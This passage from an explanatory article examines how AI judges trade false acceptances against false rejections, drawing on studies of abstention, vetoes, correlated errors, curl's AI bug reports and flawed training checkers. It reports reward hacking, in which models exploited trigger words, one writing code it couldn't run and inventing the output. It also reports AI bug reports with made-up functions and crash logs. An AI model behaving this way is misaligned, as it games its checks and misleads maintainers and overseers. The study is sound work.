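A tenth of the unresolved work is wrong, the same share as in the whole thousand, so in this example the judge's doubt is not evidence of a fault. Rejecting all 350 unresolved pieces would stop 35 wrong ones and 315 correct ones. If a reviewer who is right 95% of the time settled them instead, there would be about 7 false acceptances and 61 false rejections in total, compared with 5 and 360 if they were all rejected. But that takes 350 reviews, and the reviewer may be less accurate on cases the judge found hard.

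Missing evidence can count against the work if the author was required to supply it and easily could have. For example, if a programmer leaves out required test results, the tests may have failed. But if the results are missing because the test server was down, their absence isn't evidence against the code.

### Judges that rarely admit doubt

A rule to reject when unsure has an effect only if the judge reports doubt, and many judges rarely do. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026), ten physicians and nine AI judges marked 19,000 answers to medical questions. Both groups could label an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to decide. The physicians abstained more often on questions they considered harder. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained on at most 0.51% of the answers,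 and two of the strongest never abstained.

The judges made enough errors to have reason to be unsure. Even the best one, Gemini 3 Flash, had a chance-corrected agreement with the physicians' consensus of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect. Yet for those seven judges, a program that turned every abstention into a rejection would have changed at most about one verdict in 200.

Telling the judge to reject when unsure might do more, because it can make the judge stricter even if the judge never reports doubt. The conservative instruction tested by Cai and colleagues increased rejections of wrong answers on average. But if the judge only becomes stricter, the developer has no record of which cases were doubtful.

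Asking for a confidence score doesn't solve the problem either. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had models choose the better of two responses and say how confident they were that people would agree. GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high. It also did little to identify the doubtful cases. When a verdict people agreed with was paired at random with one they didn't, the first had the higher confidence only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

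Jung and colleagues got a more useful signal by prompting the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and measuring how much the five simulated annotators agreed. With this method, the 55% rose to 72%. These models are old by late-2026 standards, but the physicians' study suggests that newer ones still understate their uncertainty.

### Passing doubtful cases on

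If a judge's confidence can be measured well enough, a developer can test the judge on labelled examples to decide which verdicts to trust. Jung and colleagues used 500 examples to find how confident a judge had to be for its verdicts to agree with people at a target rate. Each case went first to a cheap model, Mistral-7B. Whenever a model's confidence was too low, the case moved to the next one, first GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict.

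On a set of summaries with a target of 90% agreement, this system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. It gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases and left the rest for someone else to decide. GPT-4 Turbo never met the target when it had to judge every case. Trusting it whenever its estimated confidence was at least 90%, without checking that estimate against labelled examples, covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of runs.

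An unsure judge can also look for more evidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge first assesses the answer to a factual question from memory. If it is unsure, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the results. If it is still unsure, it abstains. When the limit on wrong verdicts was 20%, Qwen3-14B reached a verdict on about 45% of the answers to one set of trivia questions without a search. In practice, a person would judge the answers on which the model abstained, but the experiment left that step out, so it doesn't show how well the whole process would work.

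These methods limit the overall share of wrong verdicts, but that may not prevent over-approval. Invalid comments were so rare in Jain and colleagues' data that a judge could confidently accept every comment and still meet a 10% limit. A developer who wants fewer false acceptances therefore has to set a separate limit on the share of wrong work the judge accepts, and needs enough examples of wrong work to measure that share.

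The guarantees also apply only to new work that resembles the labelled examples. Li's results on more capable agents suggest that a developer should set the confidence threshold again, with new labelled examples, whenever the agent changes.

### Missing verdicts

Bellibatlu and colleagues separated two ways a judge sometimes fails to give a verdict. It may decline to answer, or it may give an answer that a program can't read. When 25 judges had to choose which of two passages better answered a question about COVID-19 research, Claude Sonnet declined 24.7% of the time and gave an unreadable answer another 22.4% of the time. Claude Haiku, with the same prompts, never declined and gave an unreadable answer 1% of the time.

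Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that verdicts are not missing at random. The topics a judge declines are likely to be sensitive, and rewording the request can change whether the judge answers. A rule that counts missing verdicts as rejections could therefore reject correct work on a sensitive subject such as medicine more often than correct work on other subjects.

Counting missing verdicts as rejections is a poor rule even if verdicts are missing at random. Suppose a judge would accept 95% of correct work and 40% of wrong work, but gives no verdict on a quarter of each. Under this rule, it accepts 71% of the correct work and 30% of the wrong work, and its d' falls from 1.90 to about 1.1. Raising the judge's threshold would also reduce false acceptances to 30%, but the judge would still accept about 91% of the correct work.

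Jain and colleagues saw the harm when they combined the votes of their 14 judges. About 9.7% of the votes were missing, often because a judge had miscopied the comment or its line number. A comment counted as valid if at least eight judges approved it, so a missing vote had the same effect as a rejection. The resulting estimate of the share of a model's comments that were valid was off by up to 14.8 percentage points. They then recovered many of the missing votes by matching miscopied text approximately and treating labels such as "incorrect" as "invalid". With 3.5% of the votes still missing, the largest error was 4.8 points.

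A rule that counts only actual rejections avoids most of this. When all 14 judges vote, requiring eleven approvals is the same as letting four rejections veto a comment. But if nine judges approve, two reject and three give no verdict, the comment passes under the four-rejection rule and fails under the eleven-approval rule. A sensible procedure would repair or repeat a missing vote, and mark the case unresolved if that doesn't work.

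### The arithmetic of a veto

When one objection is enough to reject work, it passes only if every judge accepts it. Suppose each judge accepts a share H of correct work and a smaller share F of wrong work. If the judges make their mistakes independently, n judges together accept Hⁿ of correct work and Fⁿ of wrong work, and Fⁿ shrinks faster as judges are added. Three judges that each accept 95% of correct work and 40% of wrong work would together accept about 86% and 6%.

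| Procedure | Accepts correct work (H) | Accepts wrong work (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 95% | 40% | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| Three independent judges, majority decides | 99% | 35% | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| Three independent judges, one can veto | 86% | 6% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| One judge with a higher threshold | 65% | 6% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

A veto by three independent judges separates correct work from wrong work better than a single judge with a stricter threshold. With false acceptances at 6%, the three judges reject 14% of correct work, while a single judge would have to reject about a third. The gain in d' comes from judging the work three separate times, and a majority vote gains about as much. The veto uses the extra information to reject more wrong work, while a majority vote uses most of it to accept more correct work.

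Adding judges makes the veto even stricter. With ten judges, it would accept almost no wrong work, but only 60% of the correct work.

All of this assumes that the judges err independently. Suppose that 30% of the wrong work contains an error that none of the judges can see, and that each judge independently misses one in seven of the other errors. Each judge still accepts 40% of the wrong work. Three judges, each with a veto, accept about 30%, and adding more judges cannot bring the figure below 30%. If their false rejections remain independent, the three still accept only 86% of the correct work. Their d' is about 1.6, worse than a single judge's 1.9.

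### Shared errors

Real judges share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, on 1,133 pairs of responses. The judges had to pick the better response in each pair. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.21. Hossain and colleagues converted this into an effective number of independent judges with a standard formula:

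effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about five. The 3.5 figure measures the statistical evidence in the votes, and it doesn't mean that three or four of the judges could replace all ten.

Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies did not help much, since errors were about as correlated among frontier models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

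Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this. If a pair has the wrong label, all the good judges will seem to make the same error on it. Such pairs make up a larger share of the apparent errors when the judges are nearly always right. Randomly changing labels hardly affected the correlation among the ten weaker judges, but those judges made many more errors of their own.

The correlation between frontier and small open models was much lower, at only 0.07. Combining six frontier judges with five open ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Giving each of the eleven a veto would still be unwise, because the open judges were right only about two-thirds of the time and the other judges couldn't outvote their mistaken objections, as they can under majority voting.

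For a veto, the most important figure is how often every judge misses the same error. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this by asking nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with similar accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

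Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer and deliberately included items on which they disagreed, so some of the 51 may have no clear answer. Comparing sentences is also a different task from checking work. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a panel's unanimous verdict as proof, and so is the false OpenSSL report that the agents endorsed.

### Votes on student programs

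The votes that Jain and colleagues collected show how shared errors weaken a veto on a task with both valid and invalid work. If 14 independent judges each accepted 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, roughly as the real judges did, all 14 would approve about 56% of the valid comments and 2% of the invalid ones. The real judges unanimously approved about 58% of the valid comments, but also about 26% of the invalid ones. Greater leniency can't explain the gap on invalid comments, because even independent judges that each accepted 85% of them would unanimously approve only about 10%.

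The panel's errors thus combined in the worst way for a one-vote veto, because the false rejections accumulated much as they would among independent judges, while all the judges shared many of the false acceptances.

Jain and colleagues found that a veto by four of the 14 judges worked best. It accepted 95.5% of the valid comments and rejected 30.9% of the invalid ones, while a simple majority rejected only 19.2%. The four-vote veto has a d' of about 1.20 and a c of about −1.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had a d' of about 1.07, so using 14 judges was only a little better than using one at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

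The veto was intended to estimate the share of a model's comments that are valid, and its estimates were within 2.8 percentage points for all six labelled models. In such an estimate, the invalid comments it approves partly offset the valid ones it rejects. If 7.5% of the comments are invalid, the veto approves 69% of the invalid ones, yet it approves about 93.5% of all comments, only one point too many. It would be much less useful for deciding which comments to show to students, since only about 36% of the comments it rejects would be invalid.

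Choosing four votes also required the human labels, so another panel or task may need a different number. Jain and colleagues used the same labels to calculate how often each judge accepts valid and invalid comments. Correcting for those rates reduced the largest error to 1.2 points, but it corrects only the overall estimate, so a developer can't use it to identify which comments are invalid.

### Repeated checks of a proof

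A developer can also apply a veto to repeated checks by a single model. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* describes a version in which a model checks a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, always with the full proof available for context. The model rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error. In the main setting, this takes at most seven checks.

The paper compares this procedure with a single check on 300 human-graded solutions to olympiad problems. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92.3% to 85.7%, while the share of wrong proofs rejected rose from about 67.5% to 84.2%. The 67.5% figure is implied by the paper's combined score.

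| GPT-5-mini | Accepts correct proofs (H) | Accepts wrong proofs (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single check | 92.3% | 32.5% | 1.88 | −0.49 |
| Repeated checks with a veto | 85.7% | 15.8% | 2.07 | −0.03 |

The veto mostly made the judge stricter. The judge's skill also rose slightly, but on 300 proofs the gain could be due to chance. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, skill rose by a similar amount, from about 1.80 to 1.94. The paper's main score, the harmonic mean of the shares of correct proofs accepted and wrong proofs rejected, rose from 0.78 to 0.85 on the 300 proofs. Under the bell-curve model, moving the threshold to the midpoint with no gain in skill would have raised the score to about 0.83, so strictness accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

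Checking the whole proof twelve times, again rejecting it if any check objected, gave a slightly higher score of 0.87 but cost five times as much as checking it in parts. The twelve checks were far from independent. If they had been, and each accepted 92.3% of correct proofs, only 38% of correct proofs would have passed all twelve, but a score of 0.87 requires at least 77% to pass. A model tends to repeat its verdict on a given proof, so its wrong objections fall mostly on the same proofs. Shared errors can therefore also protect other correct proofs from a veto.

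Taking the majority verdict of repeated checks made almost no difference. If each check has a 30% chance of detecting a subtle flaw, a majority of twelve independent checks detects it only about 4% of the time. Majority voting produces the model's usual verdict more consistently, so it doesn't help with errors the model usually misses.

The value of the veto depends heavily on the judge. To audit apparent false rejections, the researchers sorted a sample of each judge's objections into three groups.

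| Judge | Critical error that the graders missed | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

If GPT-5-mini's sample is typical, half of the rejections counted as false were correct, and its true false rejection rate was closer to 8% than 14%. Correcting the labels would probably lower the single check's rate too, so the audit doesn't show that the veto added no false rejections. Rejecting the proofs with minor errors was still wrong, because the prompt told the judges to pass proofs with only small, easily fixable mistakes.

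For Qwen3-30B, 18 of the 20 objections were nonsense, yet the veto raised its score from 0.52 to 0.79, the largest improvement among the models for which the paper gives exact figures. The score rose because a single check by Qwen3-30B was so lenient that rejecting more proofs helped. A developer who looked only at the score would not notice that the judge's reasons for rejecting correct proofs were usually wrong.

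Because the grades had proved unreliable, the researchers also tried the procedure on a different task. Gemini 3 Pro wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised them whenever a check found an error. It scored 13 points out of 42 without checking, 17 with twelve checks of the whole solution, and 22 with checks of progressively smaller parts. But on the fifth problem, the score fell from 6 to 4 with both kinds of checking. These are single runs, and the researchers did not test a more lenient checker for comparison, so the overall gain may come from revision in general rather than from the veto.

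## What false rejections cost

Whether a stricter judge is worth having depends on how often each kind of error occurs and how much harm it does. For each piece of work, a stricter judge prevents (fall in false acceptance rate) × b false acceptances, where b is the base rate. It adds (rise in false rejection rate) × (1 − b) false rejections. The change therefore pays only if

cost of a false acceptance ÷ cost of a false rejection > [(rise in false rejection rate) × (1 − b)] ÷ [(fall in false acceptance rate) × b]

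If the right-hand side is 10, for example, a false acceptance must do more than ten times as much harm as a false rejection. The table applies the rule to two earlier results, for GPT-4o judging short programs and GPT-5-mini checking proofs.

| Change | Base rate | False acceptances prevented per 1,000 | False rejections added per 1,000 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o has to explain its verdicts | 50% | 18.5 | 191 | 10 |
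| | 5% | 1.85 | 363 | 196 |
| GPT-5-mini makes repeated checks with a veto | 50% | 83.5 | 33 | 0.4 |
| | 5% | 8.35 | 63 | 7.5 |

GPT-4o accepted few buggy programs to begin with, so there was little to gain from making it stricter. GPT-5-mini started out much more lenient. Its ratios are probably too high, because half of the rejections counted as false in the audited sample turned out to be correct.

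The base rate, the share of work that is wrong, matters so much because a stricter judge can prevent false acceptances only on wrong work and can add false rejections only on correct work. At a base rate of 50%, there is one correct piece for every wrong one, but at 5% there are 19 and at 1% there are 99. Half of the programs in Jin and Chen's test were buggy, so a developer who uses its error rates still has to combine them with the base rate of the work the judge will see.

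The base rate of buggy programs also affects how much a person can trust a rejection. When GPT-4o has to explain its verdicts, about 57% of its rejections are right if half of the programs are buggy, but only about 7% are right if 5% of the programs are buggy.

### Developers who stop listening

At a release gate, a false rejection sends a developer looking for a fault that isn't there. After enough of these, the developer may start ignoring the judge's rejections. The break-even rule assumes that people act on every verdict, but even a strict judge prevents no false acceptances if people ignore it.

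OpenAI designed its automatic code reviewer with this in mind. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately let the reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. They want each comment to have a high expected value:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(checking) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

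Here P is a probability and C is a cost. Unlike the break-even rule, the formula also accounts for the work of checking valid objections.

Suppose a valid objection saves two hours, checking any objection takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. If 57% of objections are right, each saves a net 47 minutes or so on average. If 7% are right, each wastes about 21 minutes on average. These times are invented, but they show how a judge can go from useful to harmful with no change in its error rates.

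Trębacz and colleagues also found that the reviewer missed fewer bugs but raised more false alarms as its instructions went from "only the most critical issues" to "as many findings as possible". Giving GPT-5 access to the whole repository and letting it run code reduced both kinds of error, as did training it specifically for code review. In the terms used for AI judges, the instructions moved the threshold, while tools and training improved discriminability.

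By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. Inside the company, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had written entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people.

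These figures are encouraging for a tool that people are free to ignore, but they don't measure accuracy. An author may change correct code just to satisfy the reviewer, or leave a real fault for later. People who react to a comment may also differ from those who don't. Above all, the figures cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they don't count the bugs it missed. Trębacz and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes. They also worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

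### Maintainers who have to check every report

A developer can turn off a noisy reviewer, but the maintainers of a widely used program can't safely ignore reports of security flaws. The best-documented case is curl, an open-source data transfer tool with billions of installations. An AI system that reports a flaw in curl is in effect rejecting its code, so an unfounded report is a false rejection that a volunteer has to investigate.

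From April 2019, curl paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the programme would stop on January 31, 2026, to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting". By then, according to Agarwal, AI-generated submissions had pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, so maintainers had to read more than 20 reports, on average, to find one vulnerability. In the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg shows that in a typical report, the function blamed didn't exist and the crash and debugger output were made up. He describes the burnout of saying "This isn't real" many times a day.

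The invented reports then largely disappeared. By April, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), maintainers were confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, and many of the rest described real but harmless bugs. The improvement came after the payments ended and better AI tools arrived, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

The maintainers' workload still grew, because reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In 2025, 5% of reports were confirmed, so about 95 of every 100 were not vulnerabilities. With twice as many reports and a confirmation rate of 15.5%, about 169 of every 200 are not. Each takes hours or days to assess, according to Stenberg's slides, and the better ones take longer. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) adds that AI-written reports are hundreds of lines long and often repeat themselves, though they now usually include a working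 demonstration of the problem.

In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that looks for security flaws in open-source software, sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

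Of the 45 reports, 41 correctly identified something in the code that needed fixing, but 40 of the 45 incorrectly described the code as vulnerable, although curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a minor vulnerability. Even at three hours each, 45 reports would take one person more than three weeks of full-time work. Like GPT-5.5's complaints about omitted steps in proofs, these objections were mostly true but overstated, and someone still had to work that out.

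The curl maintainers felt overloaded and, from October 26, asked people to report all but the most serious flaws publicly so that others could help assess them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). When OSS-Scanner sent 25 more findings in early December, they put off all of them until after the next release, according to Stenberg's weekly email of December 5, 2026. Any serious flaw in that batch would have had to wait too. Yet curl also uses AI review bots alongside manual review of proposed changes, so its maintainers haven't concluded that AI criticism is worthless.

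### What a model learns from each error

In training, nobody has to read the judge's verdicts, so the harm from its errors comes from what the model learns rather than from annoyance or fatigue. Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances are worse because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold a reward from good answers.

The second half of that argument slightly understates the harm of false rejections. Common training methods compare each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. If a model makes eight attempts, three of them correct, and the judge rejects one of the three, that attempt scores below the group's average. Training then makes the model less likely to produce it again.

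How much harm either error does depends on whether it is random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed errors that depend only on whether an attempt is correct. In their model, the share of wrong attempts, p, changes during training at the rate

−η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, J is H − F and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as the judge accepts correct work more often than wrong work, J is positive and p falls towards zero, so errors only slow the learning down. If J is zero the model learns nothing, and if J is negative it gets worse. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, and learning turned into unlearning where the equation predicted.

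False acceptances did slightly more damage than false rejections in these experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Based on the equation, this may be because false acceptances add more noise to the rewards while most attempts are wrong, which raises σ and slows learning. Once most attempts are right, false rejections add more noise. In theory, they make the last wrong attempts die out in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is the training time. The base rate therefore matters in training too, and it changes as the model improves.

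Errors that follow a pattern can do much more harm, because the model can learn the pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using deliberately flawed checkers.

| Flaw in the checker | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | The model learned more slowly, then avoided the format and reached a similar score |
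| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Nearly every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stalled |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalled at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapsed to 0.6% |

With a correct checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. The two trigger words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. A model that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote code that it couldn't run and then made up the output.

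A developer could not have predicted the collapse from the checker's error rate, which was very low at the start and rose only as the model learned to exploit the flaw. This seriously limits the break-even rule, which treats error rates as fixed. A stricter judge may have a lower average F and still accept the one phrase that the model learns to use.

False rejections can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Xu and colleagues (2025) on checkers that compare a model's final answer with an answer key. Of 226,000 responses that such a checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and most of the checker's mistakes came from differences in language, format or notation. Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a small model that rechecks only the rejections. It raised the trained model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5 and made each training step about 6% slower. The experiment shows that correcting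 false rejections can help, but Xu and colleagues did not report how many wrong answers TinyV accepted.

False rejections may also be most common on hard problems, where they do the most harm. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without an answer key rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Correct responses to hard problems are rare, so rejecting half of them removes much of what the model could have learned.

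The evidence therefore favours a stricter judge in training when the model can learn a repeatable way to earn rewards for wrong answers. Otherwise, false approvals and false rejections do more similar amounts of harm. Most of this evidence comes from small models and mathematical tasks, so larger models may behave differently. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model.

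At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks in training, where the checker can also have extra information about the task, but not in the reviewer that developers use. They warn that a model trained too hard to pass such checks may become overly cautious or adopt a stilted style.

### Paying for more checks

Adding judges or repeating checks also takes computing power. In the olympiad experiment in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, Gemini 3 Pro used the equivalent of 129,000 output tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) when it wrote its solutions without checking. Including revisions, it used 985,000 with checks of progressively smaller parts and 1.31 million with twelve checks of each whole solution. Checking smaller parts used about 95,000 extra tokens for each point gained, and checking whole solutions used about 295,000.

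A veto wastes the most effort when most of the work is correct. The judge can stop as soon as it finds a fault, but a correct proof has to pass every check. Each false rejection adds a revision and another round of checks. If a judge wrongly rejects 14% of correct work, independently each time, a correct piece needs about 1.2 rounds on average to pass. At 74%, it needs nearly four. If the judge keeps repeating the same mistaken objection, the piece may never pass.

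Developers can also spend the money on making one judge more careful. When Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer a larger thinking budget, the main effect was fewer false alarms, since the reviewer could already find many of the known serious bugs on a small budget. The test used only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't show whether extra thinking uncovered new ones.

### Revising work that was already correct

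A false rejection can also make correct work worse if the author changes it to satisfy the objection. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a poorly informed judge's complaints led models to introduce far more violations of the requirements than they fixed. *Pessimistic Verification* also mentions correct solutions that the model made wrong while revising, although accuracy rose overall.

The one completely wrong report that OSS-Scanner sent to curl shows how this can happen with security. According to Stenberg, it recommended replacing correct code with an inferior version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report described. The maintainers knew the code well enough to refuse, but a coding agent told to resolve every objection might have made the change.

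This risk limits how strict a judge should be, even for a developer who cares only about false acceptances. At a base rate of 5%, making GPT-4o explain its verdicts adds 196 false rejections for each false acceptance it prevents. If more than one in 196 of those rejections leads to a revision that introduces a fault the judge later misses, the stricter judge causes more false acceptances than it prevents. For GPT-5-mini's repeated checks, the limit is about one in 7.5, which is much easier to stay under. Authors are less likely to exceed either limit if they may answer an objection with evidence instead of having to change the work every time.
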